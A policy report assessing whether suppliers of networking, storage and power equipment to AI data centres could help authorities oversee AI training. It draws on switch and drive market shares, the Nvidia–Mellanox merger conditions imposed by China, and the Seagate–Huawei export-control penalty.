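# Storage, networking and data-centre suppliers as points of AI oversight

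## What suppliers to AI data centres can see and control

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses thousands of specialised chips, along with the storage, networks, power equipment and cooling that keep them running. Companies use these sites to train models, which means adjusting the numbers inside a model (its weights) until it performs well, and to run the finished models to produce outputs, which is called inference. The most capable models need so many chips that governments and researchers now treat computing power, or "compute", as a way to oversee AI. An authority that knows where the chips are and how they are used can learn a good deal about who is building powerful systems.

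Most proposals of this kind put duties on chip makers or on the cloud companies that rent out chips, but data centres also buy from many other firms. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion to build. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning the site, and the rest covers networking, buildings, substations and running costs. The split between servers and networking is rough because Epoch AI counts all non-server spending on the cluster as networking. The firms that sell this other equipment might be able to check their customers, report usage or help detect large training runs, depending on what they can see and what they can withhold.

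### One training step

Training repeats nearly the same step many times, and following one step through a real cluster shows who supplies what. A cluster is a group of AI chips on a shared network that can work on one job. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster small enough to follow in full. It has 504 NVIDIA B200 chips in 63 servers, and the developer Upstage used it to train Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters. Lablup supplied the software that schedules jobs on the cluster.

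Each step needs a batch of training data, which this cluster kept on a shared storage system from the company VAST Data. Firms like VAST build such systems around solid-state drives or hard disks, mostly bought from drive makers. When a session started, the servers together read about 230 gigabytes a second, and each copied about 200 gigabytes into its own memory over some 25 minutes. After that, traffic on the storage network fell almost to zero, because every step took its data from the local copy.

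Each chip then processes its share of the batch and computes gradients, the size and direction of the change to make to each weight. Chip designers such as NVIDIA supply the processors, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build them into servers. The eight chips in each of these servers exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range interconnect.

Next, all the servers have to combine their gradients so that every copy of the model makes the same adjustment, and one slow server stalls the whole job. This exchange runs over the back-end network, which connects the servers holding AI chips at high speed. The network needs switches, cables and optical transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light for a fibre link and back. Specialist network firms and NVIDIA sell these parts. Each server in the Lablup cluster has eight back-end ports of 400 gigabits a second.

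Frontier clusters have the same parts in far larger numbers. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt site at Meta with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips. Its back-end network has three tiers of switches, gives each chip 800 gigabits a second, and uses 8–9% of the site's power. A separate front-end network handles general connectivity at 200 gigabits a second per chip.

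The cluster also periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model from which the run can resume after a failure. Lablup measured one about every 133 minutes during the main phase of training. At each checkpoint, the chips paused briefly and the storage system received a burst of writes. These bursts were regular enough that Lablup could identify 523 checkpoints over 55 days from write traffic alone. The interval also changed with the kind of training, rising to 199 minutes when Upstage moved to longer texts, then falling to about 82 minutes when the texts grew longer still.

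Developers store checkpoints in different places, so the suppliers involved also vary. Engineers training the Apertus model on the Alps supercomputer kept the training data on solid-state drives and sent checkpoints to hard disks, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the developers of the K2-Horizon models saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and used a scheduled job to copy the finished ones to Amazon's S3 storage service. Amazon therefore held copies of the model, even though it did not run the training cluster.

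A data centre's electricity comes from a utility and passes through a substation, switchgear, backup batteries and distribution units before reaching the racks at a much lower voltage. Companies such as Schneider Electric and Vertiv sell equipment for this chain. The power a cluster draws closely follows the training step, because thousands of chips compute together and then wait together. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 50,000-chip job that might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating, with a swing every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues, who measured a real site, also report dips, but *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), which concerns the remote measurements that grid operators collect, describes power spiking when communication starts and then falling. Either way, the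 pattern reaches the utility, even though it supplies the data centre only with electricity.

### Three oversight tasks, and why chips came first

Oversight through suppliers can mean three different jobs. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which come from banking, require a firm to find out who a customer is, and often how they intend to use the product, before serving them. Usage reporting means regularly telling an authority how much computing is used, by whom or for what. Training-run detection means inferring from outside evidence that a cluster is training a large model, whether or not anyone has declared it. A seller can do KYC with only a contract and some paperwork, whereas detection requires measurements from a running machine.

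*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for starting with chips. Chips are physical objects, whereas the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and share. Large collections of chips use conspicuous amounts of power, so an authority can detect them. A seller can exclude a buyer by not shipping, and both chips and the operations they perform can be counted. The supply chain is also extremely narrow. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines.

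The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a chip. In October 2023 a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, added reporting duties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the order's test for a large cluster as more than 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. The order evidently included networking because chips without fast links between them make a poor training cluster. Even so, the duty to report fell on the company hosting the cluster, not on the firm that sold it the network.

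Cloud companies became candidates for AI oversight because many AI developers rent chips from them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares them with banks and airlines, which already keep records, verify identities and turn customers away on a government's behalf. A cloud company has billing records and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish training from inference and to add up the compute a job has used. To establish which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, the provider would also need access to the customer's code and data. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but found no systematic test of them against customers who try to evade them.

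A larger gap in this scheme is that a cloud company's records cover only its own customers, as Ansari points out, and nobody keeps equivalent records for a company that runs its own machines. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to a technology company's internal use. That would extend the law to these companies, but each would then be keeping records on itself. With Meta's 83,000-chip cluster, for example, there is no cloud company between Meta and the regulator. Equipment vendors and the electric utility are still separate from the operator, which seems to be the best reason for taking an interest in them.

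### At the sale, after the sale, and never

Suppliers do not automatically see the data their equipment handles. A back-end switch handles all the gradients that cross it, but its maker may be on another continent and learns nothing from them unless someone sends the information back.

A maker that sells directly can still see from the order who the buyer is, how many units they want and where the units should go. Meta's planning figures, reported by Ardestani and colleagues, allow 5.75 back-end switches for every 72 chips, or roughly 6,600 switches for 83,000 chips. A vendor who knew the design could therefore estimate the size of the cluster from the order alone. Vendors can also learn of such plans early, because Meta uses performance and power data from vendors to plan a site's power, network and cooling 6 to 12 months before a new chip goes on general sale.

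Suppliers can see and control less when their products are resold before reaching the data centre. A drive maker that sells to a storage-system company, which sells through a distributor, may not know that its disks ended up in an AI cluster.

After delivery, what a supplier can see depends on its contract. Large clusters break often, and operators want help. In the Lablup cluster, SK Telecom (which ran the cloud service), Upstage, Lablup, NVIDIA and VAST Data shared a monitoring system that collected about 750 kinds of measurement from each server every 30 seconds. When the job grew to 60 servers, start-up took more than eight hours instead of minutes. Storage measurements alone did not explain the delay. The teams found the cause only after they put storage, network, scheduler and application data on one timeline, and their changes cut start-up to under eight minutes.

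For those months, a storage vendor and a chip vendor had access to a live view of a large training run because the operator wanted them to have it. The partnership was unusually close, and many customers would share much less. Some equipment sends telemetry (readings of its own state) back to its maker as part of a support service, but the terms usually give the customer some say in this.

Utilities are the exception. They meter consumption whatever the operator prefers, since the bill depends on it.

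The operator keeps the model's purpose, code, training data and test results, but traces of these cross the network. According to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, links to the outside world carry instructions, users' prompts and the model's answers, the storage network carries datasets and saved weights, and the back-end network carries raw intermediate calculations. Reading any of this would require a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a link, and neither the operator nor the equipment maker has an ordinary commercial reason to install one for a regulator. Tapping the copper links inside a rack would also require the vendor's help, because it would mean altering the vendor's switch chip or the signal booster on the line.

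### Four tests for a point of oversight

Four tests help in judging whether a supplier would make a useful point of oversight:

- **Few suppliers.** An authority can supervise three companies far more easily than three hundred.
- **No easy substitute.** If buyers can switch to a rival product, or build their own, a duty on today's leading vendor mostly moves business elsewhere.
- **Sight of the relevant activity.** For KYC this means knowing the buyer. For training-run detection it means having data from the running cluster.
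- **Power to refuse, limit or report.** The supplier must be able to do something with what it knows, and the law must allow it.

These largely restate the properties that Sastry and colleagues found in chips. Substitution has its own line because buyers can sometimes switch suppliers easily even in a concentrated market. For example, one firm may hold most of the sales of a product that a dozen others could make within a year.

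Chip makers do very well on three of the tests but poorly on sight, since they may know little about how a chip is used once it has shipped. Cloud companies have good sight and can cut a customer off. A utility can see how much electricity a customer uses, but not what it is for. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a steady 10-megawatt load looks much like that of a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. Disk suppliers have a similar problem, because the same model of drive can hold checkpoints or payroll records.

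Even crude information from suppliers could help to fill gaps in the oversight of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to an owning company, but the facilities it had identified housed only 15% of the total. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, but smaller sites are much harder to find. These sites must also buy switches, storage and power equipment, so suppliers' order records could help to locate those that satellite images miss. How much the records would add is unknown, as they would also list a great many ordinary offices and hospitals.

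### What earlier work covers

Researchers have already considered networks and power. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements into categories. Seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations. Five would monitor power consumption, five would restrict bandwidth or latency, and five would require reports of compute usage. Four include checks by devices outside the chip, a category that includes network taps and power sensors. Only two include know-your-customer (KYC) measures for compute providers. No category covers duties on vendors of storage, network or power equipment. The survey left out proposals with only one policy, so someone may have suggested such a duty elsewhere, but it is clearly not a standard measure.

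Two works on verification treat data-centre equipment as a place to take measurements but hardly mention the companies that sell it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a long catalogue, raises the possibility of jointly monitoring traffic in and out of data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, includes electrical infrastructure in its survey of what verification can draw on, though its main schemes centre on chips.

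*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would use the sales records of chip makers and of server and rack vendors, naming Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo, to work out who bought AI chips. This would place duties on equipment vendors, but it would cover server makers only because their products contain those chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) do raise the broader idea in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They propose six layers of verification and discuss at length two of them, network taps and physical sensors such as power meters. They also count suppliers' staff among potential whistleblowers. They give information from data-centre suppliers two sentences, in a list of 15 supplementary mechanisms that they consider too narrow or too easy to circumvent to rely on alone. They write that suppliers' public statements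 and private documents could help reveal hidden sites, because data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips. In those two sentences, they do not specify a kind of supplier or propose a duty for one.

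## Who sells the networks inside AI data centres

Order records for switches can reveal a large cluster, but an authority has to know which firms to ask. An operator building a back-end network buys switches, each containing one or more switch chips, as well as network cards for the servers and optical transceivers for the fibre links. Different companies lead in each of these markets, and published market shares often cover a narrower market than their headlines suggest.

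### From InfiniBand to Ethernet

Two technologies compete to connect AI servers. InfiniBand comes from supercomputing, where buyers valued its short delays. It is formally an open standard, but Nvidia has been almost the only significant seller since it bought the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020. Ethernet is the usual standard for computer networks in offices and data centres, and many companies make compatible equipment.

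InfiniBand had a large lead at first. IEEE ComSoc's *Ethernet gains on InfiniBand in data center connectivity market* gives InfiniBand about 80% of data-centre switch sales in 2023, but its author did the research with an AI search tool, and the figure is plausible only for AI clusters. insideHPC's *AI Back-End Networks Continue Shift to Ethernet* (2025) reports better figures from the market research firm Dell'Oro Group, which put Ethernet at less than half of switch sales in AI back-end networks in the first three quarters of 2024 and more than two-thirds a year later.

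Ethernet's share for all of 2025 was also above two-thirds, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026). Its analyst Sameh Boujelbene attributes the shift to larger clusters and to shortages, which make buyers want several vendors. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI are adopting Ethernet.

Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026) reports that InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, while Ethernet held about two-thirds of the market. Boujelbene thinks much of the InfiniBand demand came from upgrades to existing clusters. An authority that treated every large switch order as a sign of a new cluster would have counted too many new clusters that quarter.

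Ethernet is also moving inside the rack, where Nvidia's NVLink has been the usual way to connect its chips. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) reports that these short-range Ethernet systems have entered volume production. Cooney's *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the switch vendor Arista published designs for such networks and announced partnerships with AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and others.

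A buyer who chooses Ethernet may still be buying from Nvidia. Converge Digest quotes Boujelbene on xAI's Colossus, a large cluster of Nvidia chips connected by Ethernet switches from Nvidia's Spectrum-X range.

### Two ways of counting switches

The research firms Dell'Oro and IDC publish the most widely quoted market shares, but they measure different things. Dell'Oro's AI figures cover Ethernet and InfiniBand switches in back-end networks only. IDC's figures cover Ethernet switches in all data centres, including those not used for AI, and exclude InfiniBand.

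IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) reports that data centres bought $10.0 billion of Ethernet switches in the first quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Nvidia had 21.5% of those sales and Arista 20.7%. Cisco's figures imply a share of about 18%, so these three American companies together had around 60%.

IDC says this was the first time Nvidia had led the market, but IDC (2025) had already given Nvidia the highest share, 25.9%, in the second quarter of 2025. Dell'Oro Group (2025) put Arista first in data-centre Ethernet switches as a whole in the third quarter. The lead is evidently narrow enough to depend on the quarter and on which firm measures it.

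IDC's ranking also has two large gaps. Morgan (2026), in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*, points out that the figures exclude network cards and cables, and that IDC's recent posts no longer give sales by contract manufacturers. Celestica, the Canadian contract manufacturer at the top of Dell'Oro's list, is missing from IDC's.

| What the figure covers | Period | Leading sellers | Source |
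|---|---|---|---|
| All Ethernet switches, including those in offices | January–March 2026 | Cisco 29.3%, Arista 14.6%, Nvidia about 14%, HPE 6.4%, Huawei 5.8% | IDC |
| Ethernet switches in all data centres | January–March 2026 | Nvidia 21.5%, Arista 20.7%, Cisco about 18% | IDC |
| Ethernet switches in AI back-end networks | 2025 | Celestica and Nvidia about 50% together, then Arista | Dell'Oro Group |
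| Ethernet switches in AI back-end networks | January–March 2026 | Celestica, Nvidia, Arista, Cisco, in that order | Dell'Oro Group |

The order was the same in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*. Cisco gained the most share, and sales of back-end switches passed those of front-end switches for the first time.

None of these figures gives Nvidia's share of all AI back-end switch sales, which matters most for oversight, but it can be roughly estimated. InfiniBand made up a little under a third of sales in 2025, nearly all of it Nvidia's. Celestica and Nvidia together had about half of Ethernet sales. If they split that half evenly, Nvidia's Ethernet switches made up about a sixth of the whole market. Nvidia's total share would then be close to half, about twice its share of Ethernet sales.

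### Why Celestica makes a weak gatekeeper

Four companies lead sales of AI back-end Ethernet switches, so an authority would have few firms to supervise. However, buyers can change supplier fairly easily, as the example of Celestica shows.

Arista and Cisco design switches, write their software and sell them under their own names. Celestica builds many of the switches that the largest cloud companies design for their own use, according to *AI Cluster Networking, Explained* (Sean, 2026), a guide for investors. These customers often run their own switch software or an open-source system such as SONiC, which Microsoft started. If Celestica had to refuse an order, the customer would still own the design and could take it to another manufacturer, such as Taiwan's Accton or Quanta. Celestica also has less chance to see how the switches are used, because a customer running its own software has little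 reason to send Celestica readings.

Open standards make it easier to change suppliers, even for buyers who do not design their own equipment. A Cisco Ethernet switch can generally work with cards and cables from other companies. Engineers still have to test the combination and adjust it for AI traffic, but they do not have to replace the whole network.

Changing suppliers takes time, however, and shortages make it slower. Boujelbene told Lightwave that supply, not demand, would limit sales for at least another one to two years. If one vendor turned a buyer away in 2026, the buyer would have to join another vendor's queue, perhaps behind customers who had ordered months earlier, so the refusal could delay a cluster even if it could not prevent it.

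Know-your-customer checks would also add little for the biggest buyers, since both Celestica and regulators already know that Amazon is building AI data centres. Checks could be more useful for smaller buyers. Sean reports that Arista's AI networking products have had more than 100 customers, compared with four or five in 2024. Dell'Oro expects the fastest growth over the next five years to come from "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, according to Converge Digest. Most of these firms are less able to design their own switches, so they depend more on branded vendors and would find it harder to work around a refusal to sell.

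### Switch chips

Competing vendors' switches often contain the same chips. Sean writes that Nvidia and Broadcom design most switch chips. Nvidia uses its chips mainly in its own switches, while Broadcom sells its Tomahawk chips to companies that build switches, including Arista and Celestica. Broadcom's newest Tomahawk on sale can handle about 100 terabits a second, and the company has finished designing a successor with twice the capacity.

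Supply is therefore still concentrated among makers of switch chips, probably more than among sellers of finished switches. Sean gives no market shares for the chips, so it is hard to say how much more. Cisco designs its own chips, and Marvell sells a competing line, most recently the Teralynx T100 (Morgan, 2026, *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100*). A large buyer could move to Marvell or Cisco at the next upgrade, but it could not put a Marvell chip into a switch designed for a Tomahawk.

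Broadcom has more power to refuse a customer than Celestica does, because the customer cannot take Broadcom's chip design to another supplier. But Broadcom may know less about who the final buyer is. When it sells a chip to Arista, the finished switch may go to a bank, a cloud company or an AI developer, and Broadcom does not necessarily know which. It knows more about the largest cloud companies, since they choose the chips for switches they design themselves. A rule for the whole market would probably have to cover both the chip designer, who can cut off supply, and the switch seller, who knows where the switches went.

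### Network cards, transceivers and lasers

Every AI server needs network cards to reach the back-end network. Nvidia sells the ConnectX line, which it acquired with Mellanox, while Broadcom and AMD offer alternatives and Amazon uses its own. Many designs have one back-end port for each AI chip, as in the 504-chip cluster that trained Solar Open. Card orders may therefore indicate the number of AI chips more directly than switch orders, which depend on the network's layout. But Nvidia often sells the cards already fitted in its servers and racks, so records of those card sales would add little to what Nvidia already knows from selling the chips.

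Fibre links need a transceiver at each end. The Chinese companies Innolight and Eoptolink are among the largest transceiver makers, and their competitors include the American firms Coherent and Lumentum. Fewer companies supply the most advanced parts inside transceivers. Broadcom and Marvell are the main designers of the signal-processing chips, and the fastest lasers come largely from American and Japanese companies, including Lumentum, Coherent, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric. Lightwave lists advances in lasers and signal processors among the reasons that links can now go from 800 gigabits to 1.6 terabits a second.

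A shortage of these lasers can delay a whole network, so their makers have some power over supply. But they sell mostly to transceiver makers, so they, like disk-drive makers, may not know which data centre received their products.

Co-packaged optics, a newer design, converts between electrical signals and light next to the switch chip, so those switch ports no longer need separate plug-in transceivers. Dell'Oro expects Nvidia to lead the early deployments, Converge Digest reports. If the design spreads, switch vendors would take over some of the transceiver makers' business and the related sales records.

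### China's conditions on Nvidia and Mellanox

Any government that wants to use network suppliers for oversight also has to take other governments into account, as Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox illustrates. The $6.9 billion deal, which closed in 2020, gave an American chip maker the leading InfiniBand business. The European Commission approved it without conditions. China's State Administration for Market Regulation also had to approve it because both companies sold in China, although neither was Chinese.

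China's market regulator required Nvidia to preserve fair competition in network equipment, according to JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025). Digital Watch's *China’s market watchdog finds Nvidia violated antitrust law* adds that Nvidia could not bundle products or impose unreasonable trading terms on customers in China. Nvidia also had to keep supplying its chips and Mellanox's network products to China on fair and non-discriminatory terms.

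After the US export controls of 2022, Nvidia designed weaker versions of its best chips for Chinese customers. In December 2024 the Chinese regulator said it was investigating the company, and on 15 September 2025 it published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the merger conditions. PBS reported that the statement was one sentence long and named no penalty.

Nvidia said in its quarterly filing of August 2026 that the regulator objected to the "degraded products" that US export controls had required the company to offer in China. The regulator's preliminary view was that offering these products discriminated unfairly against Chinese customers and broke Nvidia's promise to China.

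Trade politics affected the timing of the finding, and perhaps its substance. It came during talks between the US and Chinese governments in Madrid, and Fortune (2025) reported that analysts saw it as a way for China to gain leverage. In November 2025 the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced that China would end its investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain. A US official said this included the Nvidia case, according to SupplyChainBrain.

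In a filing nine months later, Nvidia still warned investors that it could face fines and orders affecting its network business if the Chinese regulator confirms its preliminary finding of a breach. As of late August 2026, then, Nvidia still saw a risk despite the American announcement that the case would end.

China's leverage over Nvidia has probably weakened in the meantime. Fortune reports that the regulator could fine the company between 1% and 5% of its previous year's sales in China. Nvidia says it can no longer compete in China's market for data-centre computing, and that shipments under the US licences for its H200 chip made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the latest quarter. The possible fine shrinks as those sales fall, but an order about Nvidia's network business could cost the company more than the fine.

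A US rule that made Nvidia refuse network equipment to some Chinese buyers would conflict with a Chinese condition requiring equal treatment. A duty to report every large order, whoever the buyer, would be less likely to violate that condition, although China might well object to the US government receiving records of sales to its companies.

### Chinese suppliers

China has its own network suppliers. Huawei, Celestica and Nvidia were the three leading sellers of Ethernet switches for AI back-end networks in 2024, according to Dell'Oro comments in Converge Digest. Dell'Oro's lists of leaders for 2025 and early 2026 do not mention Huawei, perhaps partly because American cloud companies, which do not buy from it, were spending so heavily.

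IDC (2026) put Huawei's share of the Ethernet switch market at 10.6% in the last quarter of 2025, and IDC's figure for the following quarter was 5.8%. These figures cover all Ethernet switches, including those for offices, so neither measures Huawei's share of China's AI network market. Chinese operators can also buy switches from H3C and Ruijie. Huawei also sells complete clusters in which it supplies both the AI chips and the links between them.

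A US rule for switch vendors could cover much of the equipment in American, European and Gulf data centres, since Nvidia, Arista, Cisco and Broadcom are all American. It would have far less effect on a Chinese developer using Huawei equipment. The European Union would have even less reach over suppliers, because IDC and Dell'Oro name no European companies among the leaders. It could still set conditions for equipment sold or installed in Europe.

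American data centres depend on Chinese suppliers for transceivers. They buy large numbers from Innolight and Eoptolink, so these Chinese companies hold some of the most detailed order records for American AI networks. The US government could require American buyers to report their purchases, but it would have more trouble getting records from the sellers' headquarters. Banning the sellers' products would slow data-centre construction in the United States. Many Chinese transceivers contain American chips and lasers, which gives the United States some influence, at least until Chinese firms can replace those parts.

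Strict rules could speed up that replacement. Nvidia warns in its filing that export controls encourage customers, including some outside China, to remove American chips from their product designs. Buyers of network equipment could respond the same way, and Ethernet makes this easier because a new supplier can follow a public standard.

### Is a network rule just another chip rule?

One objection to placing a duty on network suppliers is that Nvidia leads in both AI chips and AI networks. The duty might then fall mostly on a company that chip rules already cover, and produce a second copy of the same records.

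Nvidia's accounts give the objection some support. According to Sean, the company had $14.8 billion of data-centre network revenue in the quarter to 26 April 2026, almost a fifth of its data-centre business. IDC puts Nvidia's Ethernet switch revenue at only $2.1 billion for a period one month earlier. Most of the rest must come from InfiniBand, NVLink, cards and cables, which customers buy largely to connect Nvidia's own chips. Nvidia says in its filing that limits on chip exports could also reduce demand for the network products in the same servers. A separate rule for NVLink would add almost nothing, since nobody buys an NVLink rack without the chips.

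Broadcom, like the other main designer of switch chips, is also a major supplier of AI chips. It made $16.7 billion from AI semiconductors in the quarter to 2 August 2026. Sean reports that 73% of this came from custom AI chips, which Broadcom develops with large customers such as Google, and calculates that network products brought in about $4.5 billion.

The objection is weaker for finished Ethernet switches. Celestica, Arista and Cisco do not make AI chips, and by the rough estimate above they and smaller vendors sell about half of all AI back-end switches. When one of them supplies a cluster of Nvidia chips, it has its own record of that cluster, independent of Nvidia's. An authority could compare the two records and would have reason to ask questions if, for example, a company had bought enough switches for 50,000 chips but Nvidia's records showed only 10,000 going to that company. The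 company might have an innocent explanation, such as an upgrade, a network built for later expansion or chips from another maker.

A second record, from network vendors, would be most useful after chips have changed hands. Nvidia says in its filing that it has no physical control over its products after selling them and must rely on its customers and partners to comply with export rules. Chips that move to a new site need a network there, and the new owner may order it from a vendor that had no part in the original sale. Network records could also cover AI chips that their designers never put on the open market. Broadcom says its latest Tomahawk switch chip is used by large cloud companies that do not develop their AI chips with Broadcom, so even its own switch-chip sales include clusters that its AI-chip sales do not.

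Nvidia thinks governments could regulate the two products separately. It warns in its filing that the United States may add export controls on high-speed interconnects to stop buyers from assembling large clusters for training frontier models.

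## Seagate's disk drive sales to Huawei, and what storage can reveal

The United States has used export controls against a data-centre supplier that makes neither AI chips nor networking equipment. In April 2023 the Commerce Department fined Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives, $300 million for selling drives to the Chinese technology company Huawei. The case tested whether a handful of storage suppliers can shut out a customer, though it was not about AI.

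### A rule about factory tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters* describes Seagate's disk drive sales to Huawei. The bureau runs the US Commerce Department's export controls and keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can receive goods covered by US export rules only under licence. It added Huawei to the list in May 2019, but Huawei could still buy many foreign-made products because the rules did not cover them.

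On 17 August 2020 the bureau closed much of this gap with a new version of its "foreign direct product" rule. A seller now needed a licence if it knew that a listed Huawei company was a party to the deal and the product came from a foreign plant that relied on certain American technology. A plant counted as relying on that technology if even one of its major components was a direct product of it. The drive itself did not have to contain any American parts.

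Seagate had plants in China, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Northern Ireland and the United States. The plants used a laser system that inspected disk surfaces for pits, bumps and particles, and other machines that etched and coated parts of the recording heads. The bureau counts any machine of the specified types as essential if it is used at any stage of production, so the inspection system alone was enough to bring Seagate's foreign-made drives under the rule.

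Only Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba could make hard disk drives. Western Digital and Toshiba stopped selling to Huawei and said they would not resume without a licence. At a conference on 14 September 2020, one of them announced that it had stopped, while Seagate's chief financial officer saw no "particular restriction" on continuing. Within days, Seagate was Huawei's only source of disk drives.

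Huawei bought about $600 million of drives from Seagate in 2020, up from less than $400 million in 2019. In December 2020, when Seagate was Huawei's only remaining disk supplier, the two companies signed a three-year agreement that gave Seagate priority over other suppliers. In another agreement, Huawei committed to buying at least 5.2 million drives in 2021. That year Seagate approved temporary credit lines for Huawei totalling more than $1 billion, including one of $350 million that it approved within minutes.

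In January 2021 the supplier of Seagate's etching and coating machines also sent it a notice warning that products made with them could need a licence if they were going to Huawei. Seagate kept shipping until about 29 September 2021. By then it had sold 7,420,496 drives worth about $1.1 billion, or roughly $149 each, in 429 violations.

Before the settlement, Seagate said in a securities filing that US export rules did not cover its drives, Export Compliance Daily reported. It admitted the conduct in the settlement. According to the order, the company had misread the rule by checking only the last stage of manufacturing instead of the whole process.

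Seagate is paying the $300 million in 20 quarterly instalments, the last due in July 2028. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) that the fine is more than twice the company's estimated net profit from the sales, and is the largest standalone administrative penalty in the bureau's history. The order also requires three audits of Seagate's compliance with the rule. An outside consultant had to conduct the first, and Seagate conducts the other two, with the last report due in July 2027. If Seagate misses a payment or an audit, the bureau can activate a five-year ban on the company taking part in US exports. The ban would probably hurt Seagate far more than the fine, since it depends on American technology and has plants in the United States.

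### How one seller undid the ban

Because so few companies make disk drives, the ban nearly worked. In January 2021 Seagate staff wrote that Huawei was near a "line down situation", meaning that a production line might stop for lack of drives. Seagate was still supplying Huawei at the time, and had moved drives away from an American customer to do so. If Seagate had stopped along with its rivals, Huawei would have had to rely on its stocks, second-hand drives or more expensive flash storage, and the bureau would not have needed to inspect any data centres to bring this about.

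But in a market with only three suppliers, the last one selling also has a strong reason to keep selling. As Seagate's rivals complied and stopped supplying Huawei, more of Huawei's demand went to Seagate, whose sales to Huawei rose by at least half in a year. A fine of twice the profit should remove that incentive if companies expect to pay it, but Seagate evidently did not expect to.

Enforcement was also slow, even though Seagate had publicly announced its intentions. The sales continued for 13 months, and the penalty came almost 19 months after they ended. Lablup's record of Solar Open's training covers only 55 days. An authority that wanted to use suppliers to stop a training run would have to act within weeks, perhaps by requiring them to hold an order until it approved the sale.

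The case was easy in other ways. Huawei bought the drives openly and the rule named it, so suppliers only had to recognise a name. A KYC rule would require them to find out who was behind an unfamiliar company and what a customer planned to do with its drives.

The easiest part of the rule to reuse for other suppliers is its coverage of foreign companies. Toshiba is Japanese, and the order lists European, Korean and Japanese chip companies that also stopped selling to Huawei or applied for licences. A similar rule could in principle cover foreign makers of switches or optical transceivers whose factories use American tools. Chinese makers would have less reason to comply and a stronger incentive to replace those tools.

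### Who sells storage now

The disk market still has only three makers. StorageNewsletter's *Total HDD Units Rise to 32 Million in 3Q24* reports that Western Digital sold 41.2% of drives in the third quarter of 2024, Seagate 40.3% and Toshiba 18.6%. Western Digital had about 48% of the capacity sold and Toshiba 11%. The market has probably become more concentrated since then. IDC's *Worldwide Hard Disk Drive Market Shares, 2025* (2026) reports that the two American companies gained revenue share in 2025 while Toshiba lost some.

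Flash memory, which stores data in chips and is much faster than disks, has more suppliers. Data centres buy it mainly as solid-state drives. TrendForce's *Higher Prices and Shipments Drive Top Five Enterprise SSD Vendors’ Revenue* (2026) estimates that the top five makers of solid-state drives for data centres and other businesses sold $37.6 billion worth in the second quarter of 2026. The whole market was $40.9 billion, according to TrendForce's *2Q26 Revenue Ranking among Enterprise SSD Suppliers*, so these five had about 92% of it. Samsung had 35%, SK hynix 21%, Micron 17%, Kioxia 11% and SanDisk 7%.

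All five are based in South Korea, the United States or Japan, but China also has a large flash maker, YMTC. It supplied 16% of the world's flash memory by volume in the third quarter of 2026, up about four percentage points from a year earlier, according to *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위* (권, 2026). Only Samsung and SK hynix supplied more. YMTC's share of revenue was lower, at 13%, because it sells relatively few products for servers. Its size would make a ban like the one on Huawei harder to repeat with flash, especially against a Chinese buyer. TrendForce expects rising output from Chinese suppliers to change the market for data-centre drives as well.

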